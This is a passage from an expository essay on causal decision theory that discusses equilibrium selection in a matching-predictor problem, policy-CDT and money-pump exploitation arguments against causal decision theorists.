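Duplicating an option also changes the outcome with the matching predictor. Suppose the agent can do A with either hand, and the choice of hand doesn't affect the payoffs or the forecast. If the agent starts with equal probabilities for the three options, A has a total probability of two thirds, so A is worth 63.3 and B is worth 53.7, and the agent now ends at A. A also becomes the option with the larger basin. If all ways of dividing credence among the three options count equally, about 69% of them lead to A, up from 44%. The duplicate doesn't change which option is recommended under the best-payoff rule or MaxRat.

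A defender of symmetry could say that adding a duplicate creates a new decision, because the agent's credences are different. Gallow answers that credences also change during deliberation. On this defence, an agent that deliberated would no longer face the decision it started with, and would be better off thinking about the decision it would face at the end.

Evidence about past conduct is a better basis than counting options, especially if the predictor relied on the same record. But a long record of doing B doesn't explain why the agent began doing B. Suppose it starts with no history and estimates its next act by Carnap's rule from inductive deliberation. If its first act is A, its credence in A becomes 2/3, which is above the border, so it keeps doing A. If its first act is B, its credence in A becomes 1/3 and it keeps doing B. In both cases its later evidence is accurate but results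 from a single accidental choice.

Perhaps nothing should fix the credence. Spohn and Levi would welcome this, although a CDT agent with no credence about its act has no definite probability for the forecast. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) discusses one way to choose without a single probability distribution, in which the agent considers several distributions and judges each act by the one that is worst for that act. If the agent allows every credence in A from 0 to 1, A is worth at least 10 and B at least 51, so it does B. This removes the arbitrary starting point but makes the agent very cautious, because it judges A by the case in which it is certain not to do A.

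### Moving to a better equilibrium

An agent at even odds can calculate that it would expect 90 if it settled on A and 59 if it settled on B. It seems strange for it to drift to B anyway. Schwarz contrasts Skyrms's gradual model with "look-and-leap" deliberation, in which an agent surveys the equilibria and goes straight to the best one. He grants that agents who leap generally do better, but notes that they come to believe they will do A because that would be a good thing to believe, whereas agents in Skyrms's model revise their beliefs because they have learned something about their inclinations.

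An intention could supply the missing evidence. An agent that firmly intends to do A and usually carries out its intentions has good reason to expect A. But the intention is hard to justify. At even odds A still has the lower causal value, so a causal agent that leaps must do something that is a loss by its present beliefs. The comparison of 90 with 59 that favors the leap uses evidential values.

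CDT could allow this in at least two ways, each with a drawback. One is to adopt V-ratificationism, on which the agent uses evidential values to choose among the acts that pass the causal test. The agent would still two-box in Newcomb's problem, but would no longer always maximise causal expected utility by its current beliefs. Like Arntzenius's rider, V-ratificationism would need a reason to rely on the evidential values that causal theorists reject in Newcomb's problem. Adopting it would be a real concession, though a smaller one than accepting EDT.

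An agent using CDT could instead assess whole policies from an earlier point of view. Before the predictor observes the agent, a commitment to A would help cause a forecast of A. At that point, a causal agent that otherwise expected to do B would pay up to 31 to be able to commit to A. Under what Oesterheld and Conitzer call *policy-CDT*, an agent should act later as it would have committed to act earlier, even if it had no way to commit.

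It is hard to decide how much earlier. In their example, a predictor scans an agent on Friday, and the agent faces Newcomb's problem on Saturday. If the problem begins on Saturday, the agent can no longer affect the prediction, so policy-CDT recommends two-boxing. If the agent also has to decide on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, and that counts as the first decision, policy-CDT can recommend one-boxing, even though such an unimportant choice shouldn't change the recommendation.

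Whether leaping to A is a good policy also depends on whether the predictor foresees the agent's final choice or only its first inclination. In *Escaping the Cycle*, Gallow stipulates that a prediction's reliability does not depend on how the agent deliberates before the final choice. Under that condition, agents that leap to A get 90 on average, just like agents that expected A all along. If the predictor instead detected only the first inclination, an agent that leaned towards B and then leapt to A would usually get nothing.

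### Arguments from exploitation

An agent that settles on B misses a better outcome but still gets 59. Some critics of CDT think they can show a worse problem, that it leads agents to hand over money. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe a seller who offers two boxes for $1 each. The buyer may buy one or neither. The seller has put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not buy, and her predictions are right 75% of the time.

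The seller leaves at most one box empty, so the buyer's probabilities that the two boxes contain money add up to at least 1. The buyer must therefore think at least one box is at least 50% likely to contain $3, and buying that box has a causal value of at least $1.50 − $1 = $0.50. A buyer who follows CDT will therefore buy a box. But whichever box the buyer chooses contains money only 25% of the time, so the buyer loses $0.25 on average.

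A second version makes the loss certain. On Monday, the seller offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. A causal agent predicts its own act on Tuesday as it would any other future event. It expects to buy a box and lose $0.25 on average, so it pays the $0.20, even though it could have kept its money by refusing both offers.

Schwarz, in *More troublesome sequential choices*, replies that this argument uses the beliefs the buyer has before deliberating. On the form of CDT he prefers, an act must still look best when the buyer does it, and buying either box fails that test. On this view the buyer should stay undecided, and will profit on average if the seller can't foresee how the indecision ends. If she can foresee it, no act is stable, and Schwarz doubts that CDT then permits buying either box. Oesterheld and Conitzer anticipate an appeal to randomising and answer that the seller could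 empty the boxes whenever she sees the buyer toss a coin.

Gallow's own exploitation case has three boxes arranged in a cycle. A predictor that is right 80% of the time puts nothing in the box it expects you to end up with, $100 in the next box and a bill for $100 in the one after. After you pick a box, an assistant offers to swap it for the next one for $60. Whatever your credence that you will swap, swapping is worth $10 more than keeping your box, even after the fee, so under CDT you should pay. You lose $60 on average, and you could have avoided the fee by picking the second box in the first place.

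Gallow rejects orthodox CDT for other reasons but defends its advice to swap. He compares the person who picks and the person who later swaps to separate agents, who can each choose rationally and still produce a bad result together. Schwarz objects that separate agents who all want the same total payoff don't conflict in this way. He thinks the set-up disfavours causal agents more directly. If the predictor foresees a swap, it puts the $100 bill in the first box, so a causal agent starts with a worse box than an evidential agent who makes the same first pick.

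Gallow's defence appeals to the agent's inability to bind its future self. *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) examines the general principle that a bad result doesn't count against a decision theory if it arises only for agents who can't bind themselves. In one case that motivates the principle, Satan offers Eve infinitely many pieces of an apple, each smaller than the last. Each piece is worth taking, but she loses Eden if she takes infinitely many. She takes them all and ends up nine units worse off than if she had refused them all, whereas an agent that could bind itself would stop after a finite number. Meacham rejects the principle, partly because it resembles an earlier attempt to excuse decision theories by appealing to mixed acts. If he is right, the $60 loss still counts against CDT.

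Neither exploitation argument directly shows which equilibrium to choose. The buyer facing the two boxes has no ratifiable option, and neither does someone choosing among Gallow's three boxes. The $60 swap does have a stable answer, but that answer follows from a weak principle that Gallow calls *Minimal CDT*, which covers two-option choices where one option looks better whichever you choose. The principle doesn't apply to the matching predictor, where each act looks better once you have chosen it. An agent settled on B there would not pay to swap to A, because it expects A to yield only 10, so neither scheme lets a seller profit from it. The arguments matter indirectly, because someone they persuade to adopt EDT will do A. Someone who responds by requiring ratifiable choices will still have two to choose from.

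*Dutch-Booking CDT*, an online post, describes a more general scheme that comes closer. It applies when an agent's causal expectations differ from its evidential ones. A bookmaker offers one bet as part of the act and another immediately afterwards. Suppose an agent at even odds in the matching-predictor problem does B without deliberating further. As part of doing B, it can sell the bookmaker a ticket that pays $1 if the forecast was B. It thinks the ticket is worth $0.50, so it would sell it for $0.60. Once it has done B, it thinks the ticket is worth $0.90 and would buy it back for $0.80, losing $0.20 whatever the forecast was.

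This is a reason to deliberate before acting, so it is a problem for Armendt's view that an agent may act on whatever it currently believes. An agent already certain of B values the ticket at $0.90 both before and after it acts, so the bookmaker can't profit from this pair of bets. The same is true of an agent that is certain of A and trades tickets on a forecast of A.
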